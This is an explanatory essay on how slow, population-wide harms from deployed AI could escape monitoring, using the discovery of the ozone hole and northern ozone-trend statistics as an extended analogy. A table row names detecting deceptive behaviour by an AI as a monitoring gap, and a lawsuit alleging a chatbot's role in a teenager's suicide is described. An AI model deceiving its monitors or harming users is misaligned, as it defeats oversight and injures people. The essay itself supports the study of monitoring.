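# How slow, widely spread harms from deployed AI could escape monitoring

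## What is a slow, diffuse harm, and who watches for one now?

Post-deployment monitoring of artificial intelligence means measuring what an AI system does after its release, and sometimes what happens to the people it affects. Developers test their systems before release, but mostly in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce all the ways the public will use a product. Much of the monitoring after release looks for discrete events, such as an outage, a security breach or an injury to a user, but some possible harms would never take that form. If years of relying on chatbots made people slightly more prone to depression, or slightly slower to see a doctor, the effect could reach millions of people without producing a single case traceable to AI. Nobody knows yet whether chatbots do either. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, list both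 among the questions that existing experiments leave open, because they mostly test a single task over a short period.

A diffuse harm spreads over so many people that it shows only in totals. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines a diffuse impact in much the same way, as one that is hard to see and shows most clearly when someone adds many separate cases together. The paper is about AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal with little supervision. Its example is an agent that a company uses to screen, interview and hire staff. A bias in the agent's choices might escape notice at any one employer, and its worst consequences might emerge only when someone looked at hiring across many companies.

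A delayed harm appears months or years after the exposure that caused it, but it can still be traceable. Mesothelioma, a cancer, can take decades to develop after a person breathes in asbestos, but it is so rare without asbestos exposure that a single case strongly suggests the cause. A harm is much harder to trace when it is diffuse as well as delayed, and the outcome is common and has many other causes.

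### An incident and a raised rate

An incident is a single identifiable event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. A clear example is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192*, which concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who reportedly died by suicide in April 2025 after months of heavy use of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The causal claim in such cases is disputed. The OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), an entry in another public incident monitor, reports that OpenAI, sued by a 16-year-old's parents, denied responsibility and argued that the teenager had misused the product and that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged him to seek help. Families were still pressing such claims in December 2026, as KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. These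 cases give the courts a named person, a date, a product and a set of conversations to examine.

A small rise in a common problem offers none of that. In a hypothetical example, with round numbers chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, 20 in every 1,000 people have a new episode of depression each year, and regular use of an AI system raises that risk by 5%, to 21 in 1,000. If 100 million people use the system regularly, they have 2.1 million cases a year instead of 2 million. The system has caused 100,000 extra cases, but nothing distinguishes them from the other 2 million. A patient, a doctor or a judge looking at any one case could say only that there is about a 1 in 21 chance that it is one of the extra ones.

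How easily an observer can see the excess depends on how many people they can count. The last column below gives how much the yearly number would typically differ from the expected number by chance alone (one standard deviation).

| Users observed | Expected cases without AI | Expected cases with AI | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one doctor's patients) | 40 | 42 | about 6 |
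| 500,000 (a city) | 10,000 | 10,500 | about 100 |
| 100 million (all users) | 2,000,000 | 2,100,000 | about 1,400 |

The doctor could not notice two extra patients. Across all users, the excess is about seventy times larger than chance variation, so anyone who had complete records and knew for certain that the rate would otherwise have been 20 in 1,000 would almost certainly notice it. In practice nobody knows that rate for certain, and a monitor needs three more things to make up for this.

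The first is exposure, meaning how many people use a system or are affected by it, and how much. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Exposure is the denominator of a harm rate. Without it, a rising number of cases could mean that a product has become more dangerous or only that more people use it. Counting users captures only part of exposure. Parikh and colleagues separate personal exposure, a person's own use of AI, from ambient exposure, which reaches even people who have never used a chatbot. For example, an insurer may use AI to decide their claim, or a hospital may use it to set their place in the emergency queue.

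A monitor also needs a baseline, the level and normal variation of the outcome before the suspected cause was present. Suppose the ordinary rate in the example varies by 3% from year to year, or 60,000 cases in either direction, because of the economy, a hard winter or a change in how doctors diagnose. If the AI effect arrived all at once, it would stand out a little above this variation. If it built up evenly over five years, it would add about 20,000 cases each year, well within the normal range. Epidemiologists have methods for separating a stable baseline from sudden surges, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies them to reports of AI incidents. A harm that grew this slowly might never produce a surge, and an analyst who kept updating the baseline could count the harm as part of it.

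Detecting such a harm therefore requires a comparison group of people or places without the exposure, to show what would have happened anyway. If the rate among non-users stayed at 20 while the rate among users climbed to 21, a bad winter would no longer be a good explanation. But the comparison becomes less reliable the more the groups differ in other ways, and people who use AI differ from those who don't. In a survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 73% of those without a high-school diploma said they rarely or never used AI, against 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Since better-educated people also tend to be healthier, simply comparing users with non-users could hide a real harm. It could also suggest a harm that doesn't exist, because teenagers already prone to depression may be more likely to turn to a chatbot for support.

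Records that cover only AI users provide no comparison group. Parikh and colleagues liken using them to studying smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. They also report that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes. Researchers can therefore say a good deal about who uses AI and how often, but very little about whether it makes users better or worse off across a population.

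### What practitioners say is missing

For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) asked people who monitor deployed AI what makes the work difficult. The report, NIST AI 800-4, was published in March 2026 and comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two were small and by invitation, one with 33 experts from federal agencies and the other with 26 from universities, civil society and industry. The third drew 157 people through NIST's AI Consortium. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements by theme. The resulting catalogue of gaps, barriers and open questions is based on notes of what people said. It contains no measurements of harm, and an expert's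 complaint about a gap is not evidence that a harm has already escaped monitoring because of it.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Question it addresses | A difficulty they list |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting a gradual decline in performance |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
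| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little research on how people and AI change each other's behaviour |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Capturing wide effects in incident logs |

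Diffuse harm belongs mainly in the last row, where Rao and colleagues describe gaps and a barrier. One gap is that there are no agreed measures of whether AI benefits people. Workshop attendees were still asking "how to define impact?" The AI company Anthropic analyses conversations with its chatbot using a tool called Clio, and the report repeats a caution from Clio's builders that watching chats does not reveal AI's full effects on society. The barrier comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a developer has released one, there may be no central party that knows who is using it or for what, and no one can recall it.

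The other gap matters most here. Rao and colleagues take it from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, in which Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) draw on their experience of running such a database. Paeth and colleagues ask what an incident reporting system should do when a harm falls on thousands of people and is "potentially unobservable at the individual level". They list society-wide harms anyway, including an allegation that YouTube's recommendation software showed videos about election fraud disproportionately to viewers who already doubted the result. They concede that such entries are perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare with others. The editors could add the YouTube entry because somebody had already found the pattern and written about it. In the hypothetical example, nobody has noticed the 100,000 extra cases, so an editor would have no report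 to assess.

The methods that Rao and colleagues survey might also miss those cases. To keep the task manageable, they covered only measurements of an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and left out societal indicators and broad economic trends. That limit is reasonable for a document about monitoring systems, but a rise from 20 to 21 in 1,000 would appear in a societal indicator, such as national health statistics, and quite possibly nowhere else. The rate could go up even while a company did well in the first five categories, with a chatbot that worked as designed, stayed online, resisted attack and broke no rule.

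Workshop attendees said that some measurements need long-term tracking, and asked how to think about monitoring that is long-term "rather than incident[-driven]". They also asked, more than once, who should do this monitoring.

### Who monitors now

Four groups now each do part of the monitoring. AI companies hold records of how people use their systems and screen some of them. Incident databases collect reported events, mostly from the news. Some regulators require companies to report serious incidents, though Mengesha and colleagues, writing in May 2026, found such requirements only in the European Union and California, with New York to follow in 2027. Outside researchers run surveys and experiments, usually without access to the companies' records. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that the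 main weakness is that these efforts are not connected, since working out how AI affects people requires combining information about use with information about outcomes. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which monitors the effects of medicines across whole populations and links them to what individual doctors observe.

OpenAI alone counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of 29 September 2026, twelve times the number in the hypothetical example. At that scale, even an effect much smaller than 5% on a common problem would harm many people.

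### Why ozone is a useful comparison

Scientists have dealt with a roughly similar problem before. Chlorofluorocarbons were useful, widely sold chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. They expected the losses to be global, gradual and, for the first decades, small. The harm to people would have been delayed and diffuse. Skin cancer would have become somewhat more common years later, and no one could have traced a particular case to a spray can.

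The people monitoring ozone agreed on what to measure, and in that respect they were much better placed than anyone monitoring AI today. Ground stations had measured ozone for decades, and from the 1970s satellites measured it too, with different instruments and operators. Yet scientists took several years to recognise a very large seasonal loss over Antarctica that both the ground stations and the satellites were already recording.

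## How was the Antarctic ozone hole missed, and then confirmed?

In the early 1980s, atmospheric scientists expected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to destroy ozone slowly, and they had no particular reason to look for losses over Antarctica. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who had both worked on NASA's satellite data, describe the consensus of the time in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Scientists expected the first losses about 40 km up, where the amount of ozone naturally varies little. Only a small part of all ozone lies that high, so total ozone, the amount in the whole column of air above a place, would hardly change. They put the global average loss at about 1% a decade. That was small compared with natural variation, and keeping an instrument stable to within 1% for ten years was difficult, so they did not expect to see the loss in their data for at least a decade.

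Total ozone is measured in Dobson units (DU). One DU is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the normal spring value over Antarctica was about 300 DU, or a layer about 3 mm thick. A loss of 1% a decade would have lowered that by 3 DU in ten years. The actual loss was roughly 100 DU in about the same time, and the loss recurred every spring.

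Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, who discovered the loss, pointed out in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985) that the forecasts of small changes came from one-dimensional models. These models treat the atmosphere as a single column of air, in this case at 30° north, but people often accepted their results "by default as global estimates".

### The satellite and its filter

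In October 1978, NASA launched the Nimbus-7 satellite with two instruments that estimated ozone from the ultraviolet sunlight the atmosphere scatters back to space. The Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) mapped total ozone over the globe, and the Solar Backscatter Ultraviolet instrument (SBUV) also measured ozone at different heights. Within a year contaminants had settled on the optics of both, and an international panel concluded that the instruments were no longer fit to detect changes as small as the models predicted. In about 1983, the team processing the data found a way to improve the total ozone record. But its computers were slow and it had no digital link to transfer data, so processing ran nearly nine months behind until the middle of 1984. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team did not process the October 1983 readings until June 1984.

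A satellite instrument measures light, and software calculates the amount of ozone from it. A small error in the measured light can cause a large error in the calculated ozone. To limit this problem, the 1984 software started from 21 standard profiles, which were typical patterns of ozone by height. Scientists had compiled them from balloon and ground measurements and later improved them with rocket and satellite data. Total ozone in the profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units (DU). When the real atmosphere resembled one of the profiles, the software needed to make only a small adjustment. When total ozone was far outside the profiles' range, the software had no realistic starting point and flagged the reading as unreliable.

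The software flagged any value below 180 DU, according to a letter from Richard McPeters that appears in Pukelsheim's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). TOMS took about 50 million measurements a year, and a small fraction were always bad because of encoding errors, transmission errors or noise. Noise has more effect when the Sun is low, as it is over Antarctica in early spring. McPeters called the check reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983.

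In 1958, scientists using a photographic method at the Dumont d'Urville station in Antarctica obtained ozone readings of 110 to 120 Dobson units in September and October, which would be typical of the ozone hole today. Dobson instruments at several other Antarctic stations recorded no such values that year, and NOAA regards the photographic readings as a mistake. An extremely low value from one instrument could easily be an error, so it needed to be checked against a different instrument.

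The threshold was also so low that ozone had to fall 40% from a normal 300 DU before the software flagged anything. Readings therefore stayed within the accepted range while Antarctic spring ozone sank from 300 towards 200 DU.

### NASA's team checks a sound reading against a faulty one

When the team processed the data for October 1983, the number of flags for low ozone rose suddenly. McPeters explained that this was the first year the loss was deep enough to cross the threshold. Bhartia and McPeters recall that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The team soon ruled out a failing satellite or a degraded instrument, the obvious explanations because Nimbus-7 was well past its design life of one year. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, adds that values elsewhere in the world looked normal, which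 counted against a general sensor fault.

The team then looked for an independent measurement from the ground, as satellite teams usually do. The standard ground instrument, the Dobson spectrophotometer, compares the strength of sunlight at pairs of ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs to different degrees. Different people operated it, and its likely errors were unrelated to the satellite's. Many stations sent their Dobson readings to a world archive in Canada, which published them in volumes called the Red Books. McPeters wrote that the only Antarctic readings then available came from the US station at the South Pole. That station had measured ozone since 1961, and the team had relied on it before.

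For October 1983, the South Pole station reported about 300 Dobson units of ozone, while the satellite had measured less than 180. The satellite measurement conflicted with both past experience and the station data, which the team trusted as its reference. Bhartia and McPeters remember the result as a great disappointment.

The station's readings from October to December 1983 were wrong because its operators had used the wrong wavelengths, with the settings A′, C′ and D′ instead of A, C and D. The group responsible for the station did not report the mistake in print until 1986, when it called the data "erroneous and uncorrectable" (quoted in McPeters).

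The satellite team could not have known this in 1984, and got past the contradiction by waiting for another spring. In October 1984 it received new South Pole data directly from the station, and these agreed with the satellite data. The team had also found a temporary way to make the software calculate low values. It extrapolated linearly from the standard profiles for 250 and 200 DU to create profiles with less ozone. Balloon measurements later showed that these profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but the resulting errors in the maps were not large. In December 1984 the team submitted an abstract reporting the low values to a conference to be held in Prague the following August.

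### Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey (BAS) had measured ozone since 1956 at Halley Bay, on the Atlantic side of Antarctica, but did not send the data to the Canadian archive. Observers wrote their readings on paper, and the full details came to Cambridge by ship, usually more than a year later. Jonathan Shanklin, a physicist who joined BAS in 1977, had to work through a backlog of about ten years. In the American Institute of Physics' oral history *Jon Shanklin* (1999), he describes having to correct errors by typists, who confused ones with sevens, and by observers, who sometimes noted station time instead of universal time.

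Shanklin found the decline while trying to show that there wasn't one. BAS was preparing an open day when the public was worried that spray cans or Concorde's exhaust might damage the ozone layer. As he recounts in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, he thought this unlikely, and compared that year's ozone values with those from a decade earlier, expecting them to match. That year's October values were clearly lower.

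His superior, Joe Farman, was not convinced. An earlier paper had found that ozone over Antarctica varied least from day to day in the southern autumn, around February and March, so BAS expected any change to show up then. October values depended on when the air warmed in spring, so one low October proved little. As with the consensus about looking 40 km up, scientists had chosen to look where natural variation was smallest. That is the right choice if the change is about the same size everywhere, but the ozone loss was concentrated in spring, which they had good statistical reasons to ignore.

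Ozone was low again the next October, and as Shanklin worked through the backlog he found a systematic decline. BAS also needed to be sure of its instrument. In the southern summer of 1981–82, Shanklin ran a new Dobson spectrophotometer beside the old one at Halley for two weeks. The two agreed once he had corrected the manufacturer's figures for how the new instrument behaved in the cold. Monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal shift. The observers changed every two years, so one person's habits were unlikely to explain the trend. Shanklin thought the calibration might be accurate only to about 10%, but the ozone loss was larger.

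On 10 October 1983 he wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island to report ozone values of around 200 DU at Halley. He asked whether satellite data confirmed them and whether the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico might be the cause. Wallops measured ozone from the ground and with balloons and rockets, but the satellite instruments belonged to another NASA centre, Goddard, in Maryland. The head of the balloon branch replied on 29 November that the letter had gone to a colleague who worked on ozone. Bhartia and McPeters know of no record that this colleague contacted anyone at Goddard.

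In a comment below Schmidt's article, Shanklin writes that a different NASA group used to send BAS a list of the times when the satellite would pass over its stations. The stations took extra measurements at those times, and BAS sent the results to NASA. He says he also asked whether the satellite had confirmed the low values, and got no reply. This complicates McPeters's statement that only the South Pole data were available. If the extra measurements included Halley's for October 1983, somebody at NASA already had numbers that could have exposed the South Pole error, though there is no sign that the satellite team saw them.

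Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, had by then found very low ozone in balloon data from Syowa station, covering February 1982 to January 1983. He presented the results at a conference in Greece in 1984. Another commenter on Schmidt's article, Martin Heimann, writes that people there told Chubachi to check his calibration. The results appeared in the conference proceedings and drew little attention. Shanklin thinks they could not have settled much, because Chubachi lacked a record as long and continuous as Halley's. But Shanklin also looked up the other Antarctic stations in the Red Books, and most of them, including Syowa, seemed to him to show a plausible decline, though a much less clear one. The published archive therefore contained some evidence of the loss for anyone who compared recent Octobers with older ones.

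A draft that Shanklin wrote in November 1984 finally persuaded Farman and their colleague Brian Gardiner. Farman wanted to explain the data as well as report it, and would have kept checking for errors, while Gardiner pressed for quick publication. In Klimazwiebel's *Joseph Farman 1930 2013* (2013), an interviewer recounts Farman saying that the chemical company ICI, which produced CFCs, had obtained the paper early and telephoned to say that he must not publish it.

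### From one station to a continent

The paper came out in *Nature* on 16 May 1985, according to the BAS Club's *Marking 40 years since the discovery of the ozone hole* (2025). It reported an ozone loss far outside any forecast. Monthly averages in spring had dropped from about 300 Dobson units to less than 200 by 1983, according to the University of Reading. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986), by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, described a smooth decline since about 1975 that occurred only in spring and had reached about 30%.

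Farman and his co-authors suggested that chlorine was responsible. One of their graphs plotted ozone and CFC concentrations together, with the CFC scale upside down, and the two curves matched closely. Shanklin admitted in the American Institute of Physics interview that they had adjusted the axis to get this match. The graph was weak evidence of a cause, because any two quantities that change steadily over the same years can be made to look alike this way. The long record from a single place was the stronger part of the paper.

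But measurements from a single place could not show how far the loss extended. In Prague in August 1985, Pawan Bhartia presented a TOMS map for 1 October 1983 on which low ozone covered the whole continent. Ozone scientists took notice of the map at a meeting in Salzburg later that month. Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists who had first warned about CFCs, passed it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November. In August 1986 NASA scientists published the satellite trends in a journal. They had reprocessed the data with additional profiles for low ozone, and their values for October 1983 matched Halley's, as Schmidt describes.

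Ground readings from the South Pole in October 1984 gave NASA's team a reason to believe its satellite data, and the satellite data showed that the decline measured at Halley was not just local. After that, hardly anyone could blame the loss on a faulty instrument.

Finding the cause took about two more years, because more accurate ozone measurements could not settle it. Two rival explanations were still credible in late 1985. One was that air with little ozone was rising from below. The other was the solar cycle, in which the Sun's activity rises and falls over about eleven years. The satellite record was too short to rule out the solar cycle, but Halley's covered more than two full cycles, and Shanklin argued that this should have ruled it out at once. Farman argued against the rising-air explanation, saying that winds and temperatures over the station had not shifted while ozone fell.

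Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986 that the key reactions happened on clouds. According to UKRI, the ozone layer over Antarctica cools below −78°C in the polar winter, and clouds form. Reactions on their surfaces turn chlorine from CFCs into an active form, which destroys ozone when sunlight returns in spring. This explained why the hole appeared in spring and over Antarctica, which the older models had missed. NASA sent a first expedition to Antarctica in 1986, and in 1987 it flew instruments into the region on aircraft. Schmidt credits the 1987 campaign with the definitive evidence that chlorine was the cause.

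### Did the software throw the data away?

The best-known version of this history is simpler, and mistaken. In it, NASA's software automatically deleted the low readings, and NASA found the hole only when the British paper prompted it to look again. A German newspaper printed this version in 1987, reporting that the code had deliberately thrown out the low values. Friedrich Pukelsheim, a statistician, kept hearing it from colleagues as a warning against statistical methods that suppress extreme values. When he asked for evidence, nobody could supply any until McPeters replied in 1990. McPeters traced the story to a wrong answer given in an interview on the television science programme NOVA by a NASA colleague who was not then working on the ozone data.

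The correction did not catch on. Schmidt admits that he has repeatedly told the standard version himself. In September 2023, Peter Waggett, director of research at IBM in the UK, told it to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Waggett had used the ozone layer as a calibration constant during his doctoral research, and had wondered afterwards how the hole had gone unnoticed. He said the database relied on the assumption that any data that was not constant "must be wrong, so throw it out". The lesson he drew for AI was to understand a dataset before feeding it into a system.

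Farman's recollection falls between this story and NASA's. He talked about it in a British Library interview recorded in 2010 and 2011, and a reader posted parts of the transcript below Schmidt's article. Farman said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that "no-one was actually told". He was scathing about the agency for spending millions on a satellite and not paying one person to look at the results, but he added that "at least they didn't delete it".

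The accounts differ on several points:

| Point | McPeters's letter in Pukelsheim | Bhartia and McPeters | Schmidt | Farman's interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When NASA's team noticed or began work on the data | July 1984 | June 1984 | August 1984 | Knew by about January 1985 |
| Low values seen before 1983 | None reliable below 180 DU | About 200 DU, as far back as 1970 | None below 200 DU | Not covered in the posted parts |
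| What happened to the low readings | Software flagged them and staff noticed | Software flagged them and staff found them within hours | Software flagged them and staff investigated | Software flagged them and nobody looked |
| What resolved the doubt | A careful check found no fault | South Pole data from October 1984 | Not specified | Not covered in the posted parts |

The difference of a month or two in the first row hardly matters. The second row matters more because it affects how people at NASA should have reacted to Shanklin's letter. Bhartia and McPeters argue that values around 200 DU would not have surprised anyone, since satellites had measured them before, and that the surprise was the change over the years. All three accounts can be right about the numbers if the earlier minimum was very close to 200. But an occasional satellite reading near 200 somewhere over Antarctica is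 different from a monthly average below 200 at one station. The parts of Shanklin's letter that Bhartia and McPeters quote do not make that difference clear.

The evidence favours NASA's team on the main question, and Farman was apparently wrong that nobody looked at the flags. The team's two accounts are not independent, since McPeters contributed to both, and both defend the team's reputation. But the abstract dates from December 1984, five months before the *Nature* paper, and the South Pole group confirmed its own error in print. Neither fact depends on anyone's memory. Farman was in Cambridge and was speaking some 25 years later. He also dated NASA's maps to October 1985, although Bhartia had shown one in August.

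Waggett had a better case about who was told. It seems that nobody outside the team learned in 1984 how much of the October data the software had set aside. The flags also kept those values out of the ordinary results, and Bhartia and McPeters themselves write of a "large rejection of data over Antarctica". A researcher who used only unflagged satellite ozone data could have missed the hole. Waggett did not name the dataset he used, but his memory of it might be accurate even though the wider story is not.

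The correction also doesn't explain why the decline was missed before 1983, since most readings from those years would have been too high to trigger the flag. Bhartia told Hansen in the interview *Discovering the ozone hole* (2012) that there were hints in the data in 1981. Steve Norton, who interviewed Shanklin for the American Institute of Physics, struggled to understand why nobody at NASA had noticed the earlier decline before the summer of 1984. Shanklin suspected that people processing data as they arrive tend to look only at the latest values and seldom compare them with values from ten years earlier.

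### Five separate failures

The filter in the popular story caused very little of the 22-month delay between October 1983, when TOMS took the readings, and August 1985, when Bhartia showed the map in public. By Bhartia and McPeters's dates, the processing backlog took up about eight of those months. The team then waited four months for another South Pole spring, took two more to submit the abstract, and waited eight for the conference.

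The narrow range behind the filter still did harm, because the software could not calculate ozone properly where it was changing most, and this gave the team another reason to distrust the result. But the flags also alerted the team. If the profiles had reached down to 100 DU with no threshold, the readings of October 1983 might have gone into the record as ordinary data, and somebody would have had to spot them on a map. A wider range combined with a routine comparison against earlier years would have helped most.

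The check against the South Pole was good practice, but it failed because there was only one station. When two measurements disagree, nobody can tell which is wrong, and the team naturally favoured the one that looked normal. Even with a correctly set instrument, the South Pole was not an ideal reference. As Shanklin pointed out, the Sun rises so late there that much of the low-ozone season is over before measurements can begin.

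A third measurement existed at Halley, and it would have supported the satellite readings. Shanklin reasonably wanted to finish improving the BAS data before archiving them, so the most useful record in Antarctica was missing from the archive when the satellite team looked there. Slow processing made this worse. BAS was still working through its 1970s data and NASA was most of a year behind, so neither group could easily ask the other about a reading soon after it was taken.

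Sending Shanklin's letter to the right office would have achieved nothing in October 1983, because NASA had not yet processed the data needed to answer it. By June 1984 the letter would have been valuable. NASA's team then had many flagged readings and a report from the South Pole that contradicted them. From the letter, the team would have known that a British station had seen low ozone in the same month, and could have telephoned Cambridge.

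## How can a slow trend stay hidden in good data?

About a third of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared every spring, which was easy to see even though it was hard to believe. Over the northern middle and high latitudes, where far more people live, the loss was smaller and slower. Ozone there fell by roughly 2 or 3% between 1969 and 1986, or about 10 Dobson units (DU) at most. Ozone over Switzerland normally varies by about 100 DU within a year. Analysts nearly missed the northern loss, even though ground stations had been recording it all along.

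### One trend for the whole year

To find a change this small, an analyst has to subtract the natural cycles in the record. Harris, Rowland and colleagues (1988), in *Winter-time Losses of Ozone in High Northern Latitudes*, removed three cycles from the readings of stations between 30°N and 80°N: the seasons, the 11-year solar cycle, and a cycle of about 26 months in the winds high above the equator. They then estimated the remaining trend in two ways, first with a single trend for every month of the year, and then with a separate trend for each calendar month, averaged over the twelve.

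The table gives their results as percentage changes from 1969 to 1986. The ± figures are one standard error, which is how far chance alone would typically move the estimate.

| Latitude | One trend all year | Average of monthly trends | Winter (December–March) | Summer (June–August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80°N | −0.8 ± 0.7 | −2.7 ± 0.9 | −6.2 ± 1.9 | −0.1 ± 0.9 |
| 53–64°N | −0.7 ± 0.6 | −2.3 ± 0.7 | −6.2 ± 1.5 | +0.4 ± 0.8 |
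| 40–52°N | −2.3 ± 0.7 | −3.0 ± 0.8 | −4.7 ± 1.5 | −2.1 ± 0.7 |
| 30–39°N | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.7 ± 0.7 | −2.3 ± 1.3 | −1.9 ± 0.8 |

In the northernmost band, the single trend of −0.8% is barely larger than its standard error, and most analysts would conclude that they had found nothing. The average of the monthly trends in the same readings is −2.7%, three times its standard error.

Ozone varies much more in winter than in summer. At Arosa in Switzerland, the average for a given winter month typically differs from its long-term mean by about 25 Dobson units (DU), against about 10 DU for a summer month, according to *Trends in Total Column Ozone Measurements* by Rowland, Angell and colleagues. A standard regression gives noisy months less weight, so if it fits a single trend to the whole year, that trend mostly reflects the summer months. At high latitudes almost all the loss was in winter, so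 a single trend can understate it.

The seasonal figures for 60–80°N are enough to reproduce the effect. A common rule weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is one divided by the square of its standard error. Winter then gets a weight of 1/1.9², or 0.28, and summer gets 1/0.9², or 1.23. The weighted average is

(0.28 × −6.2 + 1.23 × −0.1) / (0.28 + 1.23) ≈ −1.2%.

The plain average of the two seasons is −3.15%. The weighted average gives summer more than four-fifths of the weight, so it leaves out most of the winter loss. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error is about 0.8 for the weighted average and about 1.05 for the plain one, so only the plain average is clearly different from zero.

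This sum leaves out five months of the year, but Rowland and colleagues did the full calculation for 53–64°N. The single trend was −0.14 DU a year, the weighted average of the monthly trends was −0.19, and the unweighted average was −0.52. Most of the gap between the single trend and the unweighted average therefore came from the weighting.

Weighting by precision is normally good practice. In *Statistical Approaches to Ozone Trend Detection*, the statistical appendix to the same assessment, Bloomfield, Brillinger and colleagues warn that giving the variable winter data the same weight as the summer data distorts an analysis. They are right if the true trend is the same in every month, because each month then gives a separate estimate of one number, and the most precise estimates should count most. When the trend differs between months, the weights change what the average measures. Rowland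 and colleagues doubted that any single year-round figure meant much in that case, and the same doubt applies to the −2.7%. The monthly figures are more informative than either average.

Harris and colleagues explain that analysts had used a single trend because earlier studies set out to test one-dimensional models of the kind Farman had criticised. These models had no seasonal differences in ozone loss, so the statisticians had no reason to look for any. Later models did include seasons and latitudes. Watson, Albritton and colleagues report in the *Introduction* to the assessment that most of these later models predicted a winter loss of 0.8 to 2.0% between 30°N and 60°N, well below what the stations had recorded.

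The most complete earlier analysis, by Gregory Reinsel, George Tiao and their co-workers, used 36 stations and fitted a single trend to each. Bloomfield and colleagues give its result for 1970 to 1984 as −0.026% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.092 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Using a single trend per station was probably only part of the reason, because the network also included stations in India, Australia and South America, and many published readings still contained calibration errors.

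In 1986 Neil Harris and Sherwood Rowland found the pattern with a much cruder comparison. They compared the same months before and after 1970 in the long Arosa record, and saw a substantial loss in winter and very little in summer. Rowland and colleagues later compared 1965–1975 with 1976–1986 at 19 northern stations, using the readings as originally published. Average winter ozone was lower in the later period at 18 of the 19 stations. In summer it was lower at 11, higher at six and unchanged at two. Each period covered a full solar cycle, so the comparison needed little modelling.

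Harris and colleagues suspected that the northern winter ozone losses involved reactions similar to those in the Antarctic. In the south, strong winds hold the same air over the pole all winter. Arctic air tends to pass through the polar night and back into sunlight, so any loss would be spread through a much larger volume of air. If they were right, chemistry similar to that behind the Antarctic hole produced a loss of a few percent in the northern hemisphere.

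A harm from AI that fell mainly on one group could be missed in the same way. Teenagers are a small part of the population, so their monthly rate of new depression cases varies more than the adult rate. An analyst who averaged the two rates, weighting each by its precision, would give adults most of the weight, and a rise confined to teenagers would barely show in the result.

### When the instrument changes too

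The satellite record had a different problem. Estimating ozone from scattered sunlight also requires measuring the Sun's brightness. On Nimbus-7, both TOMS and SBUV did this with an aluminium diffuser plate, which slowly degraded because the satellite exposed it to direct sunlight once a week. The software worked mainly with the ratio between two wavelengths, which was supposed to cancel the effect, but the correction was imperfect and the error grew over the years. Such a slow change in an instrument, called calibration drift, can be mistaken for a change in the thing it measures.

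The drift exaggerated the ozone loss. According to Watson and colleagues, reports based on the satellite data archived by 1987 put the global loss since 1979 at about 1% a year. Bowman (1988), in *Global Trends in Total Ozone*, concluded from TOMS data for 1979 to 1986 that ozone had decreased over the whole globe. The reported decreases were about twice the estimated uncertainty in the satellite data, but such estimates cover only the errors that people have thought to include.

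In October 1986, NASA and several other agencies formed the Ozone Trends Panel to check such claims. Its more than 100 scientists reanalysed nearly all the satellite and ground data instead of only reviewing published papers. They could not assume the ground stations were correct, because station staff had recalibrated many of the Dobson instruments over the years without correcting the earlier readings in the public archive. Maintenance and training standards also varied widely.

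Rowland and colleagues used the fact that the two systems went wrong in different ways. The satellite's error grew slowly and fairly smoothly, so it was practically constant over a few days. TOMS passed over many stations, so if its difference from just one of them suddenly changed, the fault was almost certainly at that station. The panel compared TOMS with 92 stations. At Huancayo in Peru, the difference dropped sharply in October 1982, when staff recalibrated the instrument. The Singapore instrument drifted downward for several years until a calibration stabilised it at a level about 7% too low.

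After setting aside the doubtful readings, the panel used the remaining stations, between 50 and 65 in a typical month, to measure the satellite's slow drift. TOMS ozone values fell by about 3.5% relative to those stations between 1978 and 1985. Rowland and colleagues called the procedure "bootstrapping" because the satellite and station data helped to correct each other.

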